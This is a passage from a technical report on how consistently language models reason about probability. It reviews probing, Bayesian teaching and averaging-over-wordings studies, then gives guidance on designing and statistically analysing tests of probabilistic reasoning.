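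- With 18 imagined days and β = 1, no judgment can be below 5%. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery.

Potash's residuals offer a further check on this explanation. In the earlier example, a source is careful with probability 70%, and its claim is true with probability 90% if it is careful and 40% if not. If every answer is pulled a tenth of the way towards 50%, the direct answer is 72.5% and the decomposition gives 0.68 × 0.86 + 0.32 × 0.41 = 71.6%. If the source is careful with probability 30% instead, the direct answer is 54.5% and the decomposition gives 55.4%. The gap changes sign, which fits Potash's finding that most persistent residuals varied in direction from item to item. But the first gap is only 0.04 in log-odds, and even a much stronger pull cannot raise it above about 0.1, whereas Gemini's persistent residual was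 0.28. The pull may contribute to persistent incoherence, but on items like this one it is too weak to be the main cause.

### Estimates that a model does not state

Perhaps a model has a good estimate but fails to report it. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, using open models available in May 2024. They asked a multiple-choice question about the probability that a fair die lands on a given face. Separately, they gave the model a text ending in "The die lands on face" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, which they call its revealed belief.

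The larger models almost always chose the right multiple-choice answer, but their next-word probabilities were uneven and tended to favour the first face. Mentioning an earlier, independent roll usually distorted them further. When the text gave partial information, stating that the number was even and greater than 2, most models gave next-word probabilities close to the correct ones, but ten of eleven almost always chose the wrong multiple-choice answer.

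Neither measure is therefore the better guide to what a model knows. The next-word probabilities also probably do not reveal a belief about dice. People asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others without thinking that a die favours them. In the same way, a model may prefer "1" because that word is common in similar texts, in which case the uneven probabilities reflect those texts rather than a belief about the die.

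Other researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict a fact about the situation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played games with hidden information. In one game, the opponent is one of two types. The first plays action A 28% of the time and the second 63%, so seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25.

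In early rounds, the estimates read from activations followed these Bayesian updates much more closely than the probabilities the models stated, but both got worse as play continued. By round 10, the correlation between the internal updates and the Bayesian ones had fallen below half its initial value, and in poker and a word game this happened by the third turn. Llama's internal updates began at about the right size and became too small. A probe could also recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations more easily than those in the middle.

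The comparison favours the internal estimates, because the researchers trained the probes on thousands of games with known answers but did not correct the stated probabilities. A fairer test would use the same games to train a correction for the stated probabilities. A probe trained on the information in the prompt did much worse at identifying the opponent's type, so the network had done some of the inference itself. But the model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from it. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found changed the models' play as expected in about 70% of trials of the simplest game, but did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker.

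Chlon and colleagues showed more clearly that, at least for simple counting, a model's output depends on a quantity that researchers can read from its activations. Probes recovered the running count of outcomes almost perfectly from Qwen2.5 7B. Copying the relevant activations from one prompt into another with a different count moved the second prompt's prediction more than 85% of the way toward the first's.

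Studies disagree about whether models contain more information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. The studies measure how well a score separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that these statements are almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes on the same questions score between 0.6 and 0.8, which suggests that the models have information they fail to report. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found no such unreported information in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Activations just before the answer predicted the model's confidence fairly well, but they scored only 0.59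 for correctness, slightly below the 0.62 of a confidence measure taken from its output. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that a model computes the confidence it states before being asked for it, stores the result and retrieves it later, and that this result is more than a copy of its token probabilities.

Storing a number for one answer is still far from holding a stable belief. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten candidates and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which candidate it had picked. Even at a temperature of 0, GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were named things. An automated check found no contradictions in its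 yes-or-no answers.

A simple explanation is that GPT-4o never made a pick. It could answer each question so that at least one candidate remained possible, then choose from the remaining candidates whenever someone asked for its pick. The drift stopped only when the prompt stated the pick. This matches GPT-5.5's behaviour in the previous section, where nearly all mismatches disappeared once the model had its own probability in context. A hidden estimate may explain one answer, but these results give little reason to think the model would have the same estimate in the next conversation.

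### Recall of familiar text

If models answer from recall, they should give particular wrong answers, such as Bard's 80% for the screening problem and "switch" in the golden-sheep puzzle, neither of which a pull towards 50% would produce systematically. Their errors should also depend on how familiar the text is, as in the token-bias experiments. The most direct evidence for recall is Fascendini and colleagues' finding that models fail altered riddles more often when they can recite the originals.

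A researcher could separate recall from general sensitivity to text by comparing a model's answers to several unfamiliar wordings of the same problem. Recall would not make these answers differ, so any remaining variation needs another cause. Probing the model's activations as it gives the wrong answer to an altered puzzle could separate recall from a hidden estimate. If the activations contain the right answer, the model solved the puzzle but failed to report the solution. If they contain only the answer to the famous version, the model never solved the altered one.

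Recall and inference may also compete within one network. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes earlier work in which a model first learned to predict like a Bayesian, then went back to memorising its training data as training continued. But recall cannot easily explain contradictions about invented publishers or the returns of an unnamed stock, since no text contains the answers.

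### Findings that fit several explanations

Gemini's forecasts of 3% and 10% for the same war fit every explanation in this section. The two phrasings are different strings of text. Two small sets of imagined cases could differ by chance. One internal estimate could lead to two written numbers. And "four figures" may appear in different kinds of articles from "at least 1,000 deaths". A single pair of answers can't show which explanation applies.

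Even the large benefit of reasoning mode has several possible explanations. Written steps put intermediate results into the text, where later words can depend on them. They could also let a model consider more cases, make an internal estimate explicit, or replace a remembered answer with a calculated one. Li and colleagues found that models followed a written count even when it was wrong. This best fits the first explanation, that later words depend on the written results, but only for coin flips.

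Most of the experiments in this section also required an immediate answer. In the strategic games, for example, the prompt allowed models to give only their chosen action. These experiments therefore show how models respond without written reasoning, and may not explain the contradictions that remain when models reason in writing first. Outside researchers cannot use probes to check this in models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, because the companies do not give them access to the activations.

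## What training and averaging over wordings change

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure by trying to fix it. If averaging a model's answers over several wordings reduces contradictions, the contradictions came at least partly from random variation in the answers. If a few thousand training examples teach a model to update its beliefs, its basic design was not the obstacle. But this doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill or had it and failed to use it, because training can fix either problem.

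### Learning from a Bayesian program's guesses

In the flight experiment, small models learned almost nothing from a traveller's choices. Qiu and colleagues then trained three of them with a method they call Bayesian teaching:

1. The Bayesian program plays the assistant in ten conversations with each simulated traveller, always recommending the flight that looks best on the evidence so far.
2. The language model reads the 6,240 conversations and learns to predict the assistant's words. It sees the program's recommendations but never its probabilities.

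For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant knew the traveller's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round, for flights and for two tasks that were not in the training data.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37 | 37 | 54 |
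| | correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian teaching | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian teaching | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian teaching | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian program itself scores 81% on flights, so Gemma closed most of the gap by imitating a teacher that is often wrong.

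The program's guesses, though sometimes wrong, teach a model more than the right answers do, probably because the guesses always follow from the conversation and the right answers often do not. Suppose that, after one round, flight 1 would suit half of the travellers who fit the evidence, flight 2 30% and flight 3 20%. An assistant that knows the answer recommends flight 1 in only half of such conversations, and nothing in the text explains why it recommends another flight in the rest. The program would normally recommend flight 1 every time. With unlimited data, a model could work out the 50-30-20 split from the correct answers, but the flights are random and it rarely sees the same choice twice. This may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

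They did rule out two simpler explanations with Gemma. The first was that any errors in the training data would help by preventing the model from memorising it. Gemma reached only 45% when they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the program's own error rate. The second was that the training data carried the program's information about which travellers are common. Gemma still reached 71% when the program's starting probabilities for different travellers matched Gemma's own, and 66% when they were the opposite.

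The trained models outperformed the program they had learned from when real people chose the flights. People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. The program assumes that travellers always follow their preferences, so a single inconsistent choice can make it permanently rule out a person's true preferences. The language models had learned a version of the program's rule that was more tolerant of inconsistent choices.

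The hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task. Web shopping is a harder test because it describes real products and gives shoppers goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Gemma gained 19 points there without any shopping examples, though training directly on shopping took it to 84%. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) suggest that models can learn the core principles of Bayesian inference this way. The transfer tests support a narrower claim, since in all of them the model infers what a customer wants from their earlier choices.

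### Better beliefs or better use of them

Gemma could have improved because it formed better beliefs about the traveller or made better use of the beliefs it had. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the existing Gemma models to find out which. They trained linear probes to read the traveller's likely preferences from each model's activations, then had the Bayesian program choose flights based on the probe readings. The table shows how often these choices matched those the program makes from its own beliefs.

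| Gemma's training | Gemma chooses | Program chooses from Gemma's decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |
| Bayesian teaching | 84% | 86% |

The two models are 15 points apart when they make their own choices and 8 points apart when the program chooses for them. The 8 points reflect better beliefs, and the other 7 reflect better use of those beliefs. The model with Bayesian teaching gains almost nothing when the program chooses. This split is approximate because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

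To test whether these beliefs affect the models' recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues shifted the activations towards those typical of a particular preference, such as a strong one for cheap flights. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that ignored the shift would score about 50%. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77% and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. This comparison somewhat favours the first model, because the researchers chose which layers and tokens to alter with that model in mind. The shift had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to have any effect, so neither model's belief seems to be stored in one place.

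Tsvilodub and colleagues also describe the trained models as more decisive than the program. The model with Bayesian teaching gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, against 46% for the program. But the 46% is not the chance that the traveller will pick that flight, because it comes from a formula that converts the flights' expected values into probabilities on a somewhat arbitrary scale. The model with Bayesian teaching was right about 76% of the time in the original study, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The model trained on correct answers was about as confident, at 72%, but was right only 61% of the time.

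### Training on whole distributions

Bayesian teaching shows the model only the program's choices. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, train on full probability distributions instead. A language model invents a scenario, such as a series of matches with a few known results, and asks questions such as how strong one player is. It then writes the scenario as a probabilistic program, which states how strength, effort and luck produce the results. Running the program gives a posterior for each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. If the program gives probability $p_k$ to the answer k, and the model being trained gives it $\hat p_k$, training minimises

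$$-\sum_k p_k\log\hat p_k.$$

This quantity is smallest when the two distributions are identical, and the excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between them. If the posterior is split equally between 30 and 70, for instance, the model learns to give each a probability of one half. Training on the mean alone would teach it to answer 50 with certainty.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on more than 10,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general subjects. On new sports scenarios, training brought Llama's estimates much closer to people's, raising R² (the share of variation explained) from 0.51 to 0.78. The programs' own answers matched people's about as closely.

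Calibration also improved on ordinary multiple-choice exams. A common measure groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. On the general knowledge exam MMLU, training reduced this gap from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, but only to 0.22 when it used means instead of distributions. However, a standard correction that rescales the untrained model's confidence, with one constant fitted to each exam, reduced the gap to 0.10. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.07, so training improved calibration beyond what rescaling achieved alone, but by less than the drop from 0.28 to 0.11 suggests.

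The training raised Llama's accuracy on the flight task only from 37.8% to 39.3%, compared with 75% after Bayesian teaching. Learning to report a sensible distribution about a sports match evidently doesn't teach a model to infer preferences from choices. This is evidence against a single general Bayesian skill that any suitable training would activate.

Another weakness is that a language model writes the programs, and a model trained on a badly written program learns the wrong posterior. The scenarios also leave out many details. When Zhang and colleagues measured how far each model's estimates were from the programs' on new scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the untrained Llama 3 8B. Llama is unlikely to be better at reasoning about probability, so the measure probably reflects, in part, whether a model happens to share the program's assumptions. Training on thousands of similar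 programs is an effective way to learn those assumptions.

### Rewarding beliefs and rewarding decisions

An accurate probability is of little use if the model ignores it when it acts. Sun and colleagues, who split bad decisions into errors of belief and failures to act on beliefs, also tried to train each part separately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their main model was Qwen3 8B, and the tasks were estimating an outcome from a table of past cases, forecasting hail and judging respiratory infections from clinical notes. They compared four kinds of reward:

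- **Beliefs only.** The reward is $1-(\hat p-p^*)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the reported probability and $p^*$ the correct one.
- **Decisions only.** The reward is highest for the action with the lowest expected cost.
- **Both, separately.** Half of the training examples ask for a probability and half ask for a decision.
- **Both, in sequence.** The model reports a probability and then decides in the same conversation. It earns the second reward for choosing the action that its own reported probability implies.

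Rewarding the model's reported probabilities made them more accurate in all three tasks, but its decisions in separate conversations improved much less. Its decisions did improve when it could see the probability it had just reported. In separate conversations, the model could therefore report better probabilities but did not use them in its decisions.

Rewarding decisions had the opposite effect, reducing losses from decisions but barely improving the reported probabilities. A decision reward only weakly favors accurate probabilities. If the action threshold is 40% and the correct probability is 30%, staying silent earns the full reward whether the model would have reported 5% or 39%, or had formed no estimate. The gains from this training were much smaller when the model had to report a probability first, perhaps because it then based its decision on that inaccurate number.

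Both kinds of joint training improved beliefs and decisions. Sun and colleagues conclude that these gains depend on the test having the same format as the training, but for Qwen3 8B this applies mainly to training in sequence. The version trained in sequence did very well when the test had the same two steps and less well when the questions came in separate conversations. The version trained on beliefs and decisions separately kept its gains in either format. The pattern was broadly the same for Llama 3.1 8B, although training in sequence improved its beliefs less.

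Qiu and colleagues' additional experiments show the same gap between beliefs and actions. They trained one copy of Gemma only to state the traveller's preferences. A program that chose flights from those statements was right 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. With training on both preferences and recommendations, the figures were 79% and 78%. In Qwen2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of recommendations from 37% to 68%. The accuracy of flights chosen from its stated preferences rose only from 34% to 36%, so judging the training by those preferences alone would have missed most of the improvement.

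### What averaging can remove

Averaging requires no training. If a model's answers to n wordings scatter independently around some value, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where b is the distance from that value to the correct answer and σ is the size of the scatter. Suppose the correct probability is 20%, the model's answers centre on 30%, and their standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 14.1 points with one wording, 10.5 with ten and 10.0 with a hundred. The first nine extra wordings remove most of the scatter, and no number of wordings removes the other 10 points.

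The same formula applies to contradictions. With Potash's estimates of rewording noise and persistent incoherence, it gives the following typical gaps, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the one its other answers imply.

| Model | 1 wording | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
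| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Averaging over ten wordings would shrink GLM's gap by almost two thirds but Gemini's by less than half. The limits are Potash's persistent residuals, which have wide margins of error. The figures for ten wordings are extrapolated from a study that used three.

On questions with a right answer, a majority vote across wordings can leave much of the error in place. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K maths problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. If every answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, a vote among nine wordings would be right 99.9% of the time, but the actual vote was right 93.6% of the time. Voting recovered most of the accuracy lost to rewording but did not improve on the original wording, because the model tends to fail on the same problems however they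 are phrased. On the other three test sets, too, voting never raised GPT-4.1's score by more than 0.1 points.

Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several versions of a question and then answers once with all of them in view. This is not averaging, since there is only one answer. They tested it on factual questions from SimpleQA, where models may decline to answer, and report that it gave more correct answers in six of seven models. Wrong answers often rose much more, as these four models show:

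| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |

Faghih and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases help a model retrieve knowledge it already has. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 8B, the simpler explanation is that the procedure made them guess more often. GPT-4o answered less often but more reliably, and only GPT-4.1 showed the intended kind of gain, which was small.

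### Linked answers that correct one another

Averaging treats each question separately, but answers to related questions can constrain each other. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, adapt Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for sampling from complicated distributions. The model first answers a set of questions. The procedure then picks one question at random, shows the model all the other questions and their answers in random order, and has it answer the chosen question again. After many repetitions, the answers settle into a stable distribution, a compromise among the model's separate judgments. If the model has accepted "Polaris is the brightest star" and rejected the same claim about the North Star, either answer may change when the model sees the other.

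Choi and colleagues had two models without instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B, judge whether claims were true. The claims were answers to TruthfulQA questions and proposed solutions to GSM8K problems. The last two rows of the table use sets of 64 claims.

| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, OLMo | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim alone | 59% | 61% | 53% | 60% |
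| One pass in random order, earlier answers visible | 72% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| Repeated resampling | 74% | 78% | 89% | 87% |

In every column, most of the improvement comes from showing the model any other answers. Part of that is probably familiarity with the format, since models without instruction training do poorly on a task they are shown only once. Resampling adds another 2 to 10 points but requires many more calls to the model.

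These gains are larger than those from voting over wordings, because related questions draw on other information the model has learned. But resampling can make a shared error more consistent. Suppose two false claims mean the same thing. The model accepts either one with probability 95% if it has accepted the other, and 20% if it has rejected the other. In the long run, the probability m of accepting a claim satisfies $m=0.95m+0.2(1-m)$, so m is 80%. The two answers agree 92% of the time, but each is wrong 80% of the time.

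Choi and colleagues observed an error of this kind when they asked Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The version without instruction training favoured some numbers when it produced them one at a time, but resampling each number given the others largely corrected this. The instruction-trained version had a stronger bias, which remained after resampling.

### New tasks and new wordings

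The tests of trained models mostly change the problem rather than its phrasing. Qiu and colleagues changed the product and the number of features. Zhang and colleagues held out whole patterns of evidence, such as a player who usually wins but loses one match. Sun and colleagues tested new costs and added the option of deferring a decision. These are demanding tests of whether a skill transfers, but they do not show whether a trained model gives the same probability when someone rephrases the question. Qiu and colleagues also tried a different format, with plain numbers in place of times and prices, but only on Gemma before training.

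In the closest test, Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds of each conversation. This should not affect a Bayesian, and they found no significant change in how often the trained models agreed with the program. The models could still have answered individual questions differently while scoring the same, as happened in the rewording experiments. Choi and colleagues also shuffle the questions, but they do it as part of their method and keep the wording of each question fixed.

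Some evidence suggests that training gains would shrink under new wordings. Qwen3 8B benefited less from training in sequence when the decision was moved to a separate conversation, even though the task and the costs were the same. However, Gemma's gains persisted when the text changed from short lists of flight details to long product descriptions, which is a much bigger change than a paraphrase. Gemma therefore probably didn't learn only to respond to particular phrases, but it could recommend the right product more often and still change its recommendation when the shopper rewords the request.

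## How to design a test of probabilistic reasoning

Several results in this report are hard to interpret because researchers treated a model's choice between lettered answers as a belief, marked a careful answer wrong, or asked each wording only once. A test designer can avoid most of these problems by making the choices below in order, because each choice limits the later ones.

### The claim and the theory behind it

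The first choice is what the test should establish, because each kind of claim needs different data.

| Claim | Data needed | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An exact answer for every item | Marking a defensible reading as wrong |
| Stability | Several wordings, each asked more than once | Mistaking randomness for an effect of wording |
| Coherence | Linked questions, with or without an answer key | Taking coherent answers to be correct |
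| Updating | Evidence with known likelihoods, or the model's own | Blaming the update for a bad prior |

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes plain failure from performance that looks adequate but changes when the task changes slightly. A test with one wording per item can detect only plain failure.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a designer must also state a theory of capability, an account of what the ability is and how it produces scores. Without one, nobody can say what a higher score means. Most benchmarks use the simplest theory without stating it. This theory comes from human testing and treats each score as a true score plus random error, so the average over items measures ability. Other theories give more weight to items that separate strong test-takers from weak ones, or treat ability as a set of skills. On the screening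 problem, a model that ignores the base rate and a model that makes an arithmetic error both score zero. A designer who treats using base rates and doing arithmetic as separate skills needs some items that require only one of them.

The simplest theory fits language models badly because their errors depend on wording. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for it:

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

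where $\phi_i$ is the score on item i, $\theta_i$ the true score, $s(x_i)$ the effect of the wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ random error. To check whether the original wording is typical, they compare its score with the average over rewordings:

$$D_i=\phi_i^{\text{orig}}-\bar\phi_i.$$

If a model solves an item in 90% of runs with the original wording and 70% with the rewordings, $D_i$ is 20 percentage points. Across seven small open models, the discrepancy reached 15 points in either direction, depending on the model and the task. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, it was roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task. In a probability test, $\phi_i$ can be the probability the model states, which would also reveal changes too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

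The average over rewordings equals the true score only if the effects of wording cancel out across all natural phrasings, and nobody can list them all. If one language model writes all the rewordings, the average also reflects that model's style. Jo and Wilson accept these limits and use the comparison to check robustness, not to find the true score.

### Items, rewordings and altered problems

The safest test items come from a program that draws the priors and likelihoods at random, inserts them into a story with invented names and calculates the answer. Rewriting known puzzles by hand is less reliable, because some models recognised the puzzles that Avena and colleagues had disguised.

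Some random items need filtering out. Potash kept only those whose answers lay between 10% and 90% and whose hidden fact made a real difference to the outcome, because a model can hardly be incoherent about an event that is almost certain. Items based on existing text also need checking. Potash had language models split 1,500 published claims into parts and rename everything in them, and only 849 passed two further rounds of automated checks.

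Items that are too easy can hide an effect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which a preference for certain answer positions was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A small pilot can find the right difficulty, but pilot items that influenced the design should not count towards the final result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, chose two topics because they had shown the clearest shifts in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main experiment.

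Each rewording must have the same correct answer. Messing requires that all wordings share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. For a Bayesian problem, it also helps to give each version to someone who has not seen the others and ask them for the prior and the likelihoods. If their figures differ between versions, the correct answer may differ too.

The test also needs altered problems, ideally ones for which the remembered answer and the typical human error are both wrong. Suppose the screening test comes out positive for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people. A positive result carries no information, so the probability of illness stays at the base rate of 1%. A model that recites the usual solution will answer about 7.5%, and one that neglects the base rate will answer 80%, so a wrong answer shows which mistake the model made. Each altered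 problem also needs a control with the same logic in an unfamiliar story.

### How the model answers

A coherence test needs a separate conversation for every question, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. An updating test may need one running conversation, since the order of the evidence is part of the task. The designer should also decide in advance whether to use written numbers or token probabilities, and avoid comparing one model's written numbers with another's token probabilities.

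The reasoning setting and access to tools determine what the test measures. A model that runs code may do very well on Bayesian problems, but its score then reflects the model and the code together. Providers' effort labels also need checking. Potash compared reasoning token counts across effort levels to confirm that each setting had an effect, and raised the token limit when it had cut off models' answers.

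Extracting the answer can introduce errors too. A response may contain several numbers between 0 and 1, some of which belong to the explanation. Potash applied one set of extraction rules to every response, which changed 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers, and he checked each change against the text by hand.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, unless users will run the model that way. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false item right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. With one run per item, the lower temperature doesn't help either, because the total variance is 1/4 at both settings.

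### Rotating the options

Models often give an option a higher probability because of its position in a list. A test can correct for this by rotating the options so that each appears once in every position, then averaging each option's probabilities. Suppose a model would give rain 50%, snow 30% and sun 20% if position had no effect, but position A adds 10 percentage points, position B subtracts 2 and position C subtracts 8. Averaging over the three rotations recovers the original 50%, 30% and 20%, because the three shifts sum to zero.

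| Order (A, B, C) | Rain | Snow | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow, sun | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Sun, rain, snow | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Snow, sun, rain | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Each option receives each of the three adjustments once. The probabilities in every row must sum to 100%, so the adjustments sum to zero and cancel in the average. Samanta and colleagues prove this for any number of options. Five options take five calls, whereas trying every order would take 120.

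The proof assumes that a position adds the same number of percentage points to any option. That cannot hold near the ends of the scale, since an option at 95% cannot gain another 10 points. If position instead multiplies the odds between options, a tester can cancel its effect by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting the averages back, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) uses the same three rotations and averages the model's scores before turning them into probabilities. Rotation also keeps most neighbouring options next to each other, so it may not remove an effect that one option has on the next.

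### How many items

For a score p on n independent items, each right or wrong, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Average accuracy was 0.59 on the 20 counterintuitive problems from Avena and colleagues. If this were one model's score, its standard error would be about 0.11, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) would run from 0.37 to 0.81. With 200 problems, the standard error would be 0.035 and the interval 0.52 to 0.66. Averaging four runs per problem, as they did, reduces the error somewhat but is no substitute for adding new problems.

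The standard error formula fails on small tests. It gives a score of 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero, as if the model's next answer were certain to be right. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; a different paper from Jo and Wilson's) recommends Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for proportions, or Bayesian ones. With the uniform prior from the coin example, a perfect score on 20 items gives a 95% Bayesian interval from 0.84 to almost 1.

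Rewordings do not count as extra items. Twenty items in ten wordings produce 200 answers, but a model that misses an item in one wording will probably miss it in the others. With m wordings per item and a correlation ρ between answers to the same item, the answers are worth

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, the 200 answers are worth about 24, and the standard error is 0.10 instead of 0.035. Miller gives a real example from a maths test that asks the same questions in ten languages. The standard error was 0.9 percentage points when he treated every answer as independent and 1.6 when he grouped the translations. Kaplan, who uses six paraphrases per question, likewise treats the question as the independent unit. To get an interval, researchers can resample whole items, keeping all of an item's wordings together, though Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections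 for grouping still gave unreliable intervals on small tests.

Adding items does not reduce an error that all the items share. If the opening instruction typically shifts the whole test's score by two points, the error stays near two points even with 5,000 items. Only testing with more versions of the instruction will reduce it. Messing recommends a pilot to find the largest source of error. In his analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, that source was the choice of items. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same number of calls on more questions and then on more wordings. Adding items is therefore usually the first priority for measuring accuracy, though measuring stability still requires asking the same questions repeatedly.

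Models should be compared item by item. Suppose model A solves 118 of 200 items and model B solves 104. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference of seven points is only 1.4 standard errors. But if A alone solves 22 items and B alone solves 8, McNemar's z is 14/√30, or 2.6, which is good evidence that A is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged runs.

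Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Seven models form 21 pairs, so at the 5% level about one pair would show a significant difference by chance even if all seven were equal. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this and calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given difference.

### What to report

Total scores can hide changes on individual items, so a report should give the share of items whose result changed, or the average change in the stated probability. It should also show the results for each wording separately, since one faulty rewording can cause most of the changes.

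These figures mean little without a baseline from identical prompts. Suppose a model's result changes on 14% of items when the wording changes, and on 10% when the researcher sends the same prompt twice. Most of the apparent effect of wording is then randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one sample per prompt confuse randomness with the effect of the prompt.

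A second measure from Jo and Wilson illustrates the risk of mistaking chance for an effect of wording. They calculate how far the score on each rewording is from the item's average, and report distances of 10 to 50 points. But they appear to have asked each rewording only once, so each score was 0% or 100%. A model with a 70% chance of success on every wording would then show an average distance of 42 points, even though wording had no effect on it.

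To test whether a model's answers are stable under rephrasing, the designer should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check whether the data rule out a change of that size. A small or statistically insignificant change does not prove stability, because the test may have been too small to detect a larger one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a margin of two percentage points when it tests whether shuffling the answer options affects scores on a law school admission exam.

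Showing that a model shares a human bias requires people's answers to the same items. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence. Avena and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which many of the models' errors on classic bias tests were not human-like, including calculation slips and wrong answers after correct reasoning. A useful test checks whether models and people choose the same wrong answer. Both should also receive the same information. For example, the prompt in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives the odds for a game like the four-button one described earlier, so a player doesn't have to guess the likelihoods.

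### A worked design

A team could use the following three-part test to check whether a model gives accurate, stable and coherent probabilities on short problems, at its medium reasoning setting and without tools.

| Part | Items | Questions per item | Wordings | Runs | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with figures | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 600 |
| Altered problems and controls | 30 pairs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
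| Problems in words | 50 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | | | 1,860 |

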